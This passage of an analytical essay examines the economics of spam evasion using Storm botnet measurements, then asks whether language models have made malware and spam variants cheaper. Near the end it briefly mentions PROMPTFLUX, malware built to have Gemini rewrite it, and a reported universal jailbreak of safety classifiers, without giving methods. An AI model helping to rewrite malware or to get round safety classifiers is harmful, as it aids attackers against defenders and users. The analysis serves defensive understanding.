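Storm's old version kept making money because many people had poor filters. When the researchers had Storm's bots send the pharmacy spam to test accounts, Gmail let about 0.007% of it into the inbox, Yahoo 0.002% and Hotmail none. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of those would have had to lead to a visit to produce the 10,522 visits the researchers counted. People hardly ever respond to spam that readily, so most visitors must have used providers with weaker filters.

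The three big services accounted for about 16.5% of Storm's addresses. If their users bought as often as everyone else once the mail arrived, a variant that got past all three filters would have raised sales by about a fifth, worth about $750 a day to the spammer. Hotmail had volunteers label new messages every day to train its filter, so the variant might not have worked there for long. Spammers could instead look for easier targets, and address prices suggest that they did. Addresses at the big free services sold for about half the price of others, and Stone-Gross and colleagues think the reason was those services' better filters.

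Spammers sometimes kept using bots and domains after they were detected. About 62% of the Storm bots that reported deliveries were on one large blocklist before the researchers saw them receive spamming orders. Storm's operators used them anyway, since some mail providers ignored such lists. The pharmacy's domains appeared on a blocklist after an average of 18 minutes but stayed in use for an average of 5.6 days. Kreibich and colleagues say that spammers generally dropped domains fairly soon after listing, so a few long-lived ones (the longest lasted 86 days) may account for much of that average.

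Some of Storm's users made even less effort. One share scam sent everybody the same picture until someone loaded a new one into the template, although image spammers had been varying each copy since 2006. Job advertisements recruiting people to launder money used fixed domain names, which are easy to block. But 65% of all Storm mailings lasted less than two hours. A spammer doesn't need a variant if the mailing ends before filters start blocking it, and the next mailing may be for a different scam.

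Others may have failed to adapt because they didn't know they were losing anything, like the owners of the old bulk-mail programs that still matched SpamAssassin's rules years later. Such losses are hard to notice when sales are as rare as Storm's. A spammer who sends 12 million messages and expects one sale will get none about 37% of the time, even if the filters haven't changed.

### Whether language models have made variants cheaper

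By the calculation above, a language model that rewords messages or rewrites programs speeds up attackers only where making the variant is a large part of the cost. Storm's word lists already varied each message for almost nothing, and packers did the same for files. Rewording emails or rewriting programs also doesn't help a shop find a new bank.

Suppose a language model reduces the cost of a malware variant from $15 to $1. In the earlier example, the total cost for an attacker who can test his work would fall from about $176 to $106, or 40%. For one who can't test, it would fall from $575 to $505, or 12%, because he still pays for the failed mailings. Cheaper variants therefore make it more important for defenders to deny attackers feedback.

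The saving from language models could be larger for work that now takes a skilled programmer, such as rewriting the inner code of an exploit kit or inventing a new form of cloaking, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not yet show this. PROMPTFLUX, malware meant to have Google's Gemini rewrite it every hour, was still experimental in November 2025. Criminals were still paying crypting services between $15 and $1,000 when police seized several of them in May 2025, which suggests that language models had not made those services unnecessary. Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2026 that experts using automated tools had found a universal jailbreak for safety classifiers, but only with considerable effort.

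Crypting services' prices would be a better guide than examples of AI-written malware to whether language models have made evasion much cheaper. If they have, these services should be charging less for a file that gets past the same antivirus products for the same number of days. The comparison has to keep the products and the number of days the same, because a service might charge the same as before for a file that now stays undetected for half as long.
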